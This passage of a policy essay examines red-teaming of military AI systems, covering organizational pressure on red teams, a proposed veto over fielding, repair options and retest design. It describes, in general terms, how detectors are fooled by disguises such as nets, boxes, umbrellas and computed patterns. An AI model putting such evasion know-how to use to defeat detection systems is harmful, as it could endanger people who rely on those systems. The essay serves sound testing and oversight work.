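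They don't think an organization has to fix everything. It should know what it has chosen to leave alone.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides better evidence on how organizations behave. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI. Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when changes were expensive. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, or blue team, win to avoid trouble later. Another described finding a way into the system behind a weather program. Managers ordered the team to stop its attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

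The red teams were also weak within their organizations. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The sample is small, and none of the cases is about weapons. The researchers also recruited some participants through other participants, who may have had similar complaints. But military programs also have deadlines and senior people with reputations to protect. The letter from Senator Warren's office cites an earlier, December 2025 GAO audit, which found that the policies covering most Pentagon spending on weapons largely did not reflect the practice of involving testers early. By August 2026, the Pentagon had addressed none of the audit's 13 recommendations.

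Independence also has a practical benefit. One of the Chinese red teamers said that people who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws along the same lines. An outside team would know less about the system but might try something its builders had never considered.

### Should a red team be able to block a system?

In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), defense analyst Branko Ruzic says he wants red teams to have formal authority to stop the military from fielding a flawed system. Program managers can currently acknowledge a red team's finding, call the risk acceptable and field the system anyway. Ruzic begins with a US Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, killing both crew members. He warns that a similar error in an AI model would repeat on every machine that runs it.

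Ruzic says cyber red teams already have the power to stop a system. That doesn't match what happened with NGC2, the Army's new command network, where the warning came from the official responsible for authorizing the system.

The case against a veto is that a flawed system may still be better than none. Suppose a unit without a detector spots 50% of enemy trucks. With the detector it spots 70%, but only 30% of those that use a trick the red team has found, because soldiers who rely on the software search less carefully themselves. If a share *q* of the trucks use the trick, the unit with the detector spots

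0.70(1 − *q*) + 0.30*q*

This equals 50% when *q* is 0.5, so the detector helps if fewer than half the trucks use the trick. The red team can measure the 30%, but the commander is better placed to estimate *q* and to know how the unit would manage without the detector.

This argument gets weaker with time. An enemy who discovers the trick will use it on every truck, and *q* will approach 1, so a decision to accept the flaw may be wrong two months later.

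A veto would give program managers a good reason to involve the red team early, since a block just before fielding costs the most. It would also give them a reason to choose a lenient team or restrict its access. Ren and colleagues' interviewees describe pressure to be lenient even without a formal veto.

Anyone with a veto also needs a standard for how serious a flaw must be to block a system. If Sinha and colleagues are right about unpatchable flaws, a skilled team with full access will nearly always find a flaw, so a rule against fielding any system with a known flaw would ban almost every vision model. A more workable rule might block a detector only if a team without access to the model can halve its detection rate using materials an enemy is likely to have.

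Leaving the decision to commanders and program managers is faster, and sometimes speed matters most. Ruzic counters that testing takes weeks, while a friendly-fire disaster would cause months of delay. This argument is persuasive when a system isn't needed urgently, but less so when soldiers are already under drone attack, as American troops in the Middle East were when the Army rushed connected air defenses to them.

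A better arrangement might let the red team block a system by default, but allow a named senior official to overrule the block in writing for a limited time. The official would have to state the flaw, the reason for going ahead and the date of the next review. This would preserve the commander's judgment but make it harder for a finding to disappear.

### Repairs and workarounds

Suppose a detector misses trucks under nets. The program office has several options, and it can combine them.

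| Response | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the model | Add pictures of trucks under nets | It may learn only those nets, or start marking bushes |
| Limit where it is used | Keep it out of woodland | Someone has to recognize when the limit applies |
| Change the operators' procedure | Have a soldier also search the unmarked images | It takes time and attention |
| Go back to an earlier version | Reload last month's model | The old model may have the same flaw |
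| Accept the flaw | Field the detector with a written warning | The enemy may find the same trick |

Limits on a system's use work better for natural conditions, such as forest or snow, than for deception. Soldiers can see what conditions they are in, but not that the enemy has put a computed pattern on a truck that the software has missed.

The Department of Defense manual tells testers to support fielded systems that can return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version should work well if an update was faulty or someone poisoned the latest training data, but it won't help much against a weakness that every version shares.

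Operators can also override a system too early. Test pilots in a DARPA air combat program often did so because they distrusted the AI's unfamiliar tactics, according to the FAS memo on benchmarking. So a rule that lets soldiers switch the software off should come with practice in judging when to do so. Ruzic wants battalion and brigade commanders to have such rules in advance, along with a manual procedure to fall back on. Otherwise a commander might leave a faulty system running, or switch off a good one after a single odd result.

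An office that accepts a flaw should also decide what would make it reconsider. The manual requires a plan to monitor the system for changes that call for more testing. A new sensor would call for more testing, and so would evidence that the enemy has learned to exploit the flaw.

### Why a retest needs new tricks

Retraining is the repair most likely to seem more effective than it is. For example, a red team might test a person detector with 40 approaches in each condition, then test it again after the developers retrain it on pictures of people hiding under boxes.

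| Condition | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disguise | 38 of 40 (95%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Cardboard box, now in the training data | 8 of 40 (20%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Open umbrella, never in the training data | 8 of 40 (20%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| False alarms per hour | 2 | 6 |

If the testers used only the box, they would report a rise from 20% to 90% and probably declare the flaw fixed. The umbrella result suggests the detector has mostly learned about boxes. Chance alone would produce a rise from 8 to 10 or more about 39% of the time, so the retraining may not have helped with umbrellas at all.

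An enemy who learned that boxes no longer worked would stop using them. If one attacker in ten still used a box and nine used umbrellas, the detector would find about 32% of the attackers (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.25).

The false alarms matter too. A detector that reports every box will find people under boxes, but the squad may start ignoring it.

Testing one new disguise isn't enough, because 40 approaches with an umbrella would reveal little about how the detector would handle a sheet or a somersault. The red team would learn more about unfamiliar disguises by trying five of them eight times each. The result for each disguise would be less precise, but the team would see whether the detector failed against one of them or nearly all of them.

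The red team also has to keep some disguises secret. Once the developers have pictures of a disguise, they can train the detector on them, and the disguise no longer tests how the detector handles something new. A team could withhold disguises as the manual withholds test data, although this leaves a known weakness unrepaired for a while. For example, it could keep two of its five new disguises secret until after the retest, then hand them over and invent others.

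A retest should also include old attacks. A manager told one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees to use his imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. A retest should check that assumption. Later retraining can also undo an earlier fix.

No army can repeat a field trial every time it updates a model, especially if soldiers retrain it overnight. Testers could automatically replay recordings of every earlier attack after each update, which would catch old flaws that had returned. They would then need a live red team only occasionally, to try attacks that aren't in the recordings.

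### How far public cases go

A full public record of a repair would include the original finding, the change and a retest with old and new attacks. NGC2 has a partial record. The security memo said the Army couldn't see users' actions, and the following year monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly. For most of the other repairs, the public record contains only general assurances from the Army and its contractor.

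DARPA hasn't said whether the Squad X detector ever faced the Marines' disguises again.

RAND's radar simulation is better evidence of a repair, because retraining the detector reversed nearly all the performance it had lost to the metal reflectors. But the repair was tested only in simulation, and only against the kind of attack the detector had just been trained on.

An army could publish more without helping an enemy. It could report how many serious flaws it had found, how many it had fixed, and how many of those fixes had passed a retest by a different team, all without revealing which disguise had fooled the system.
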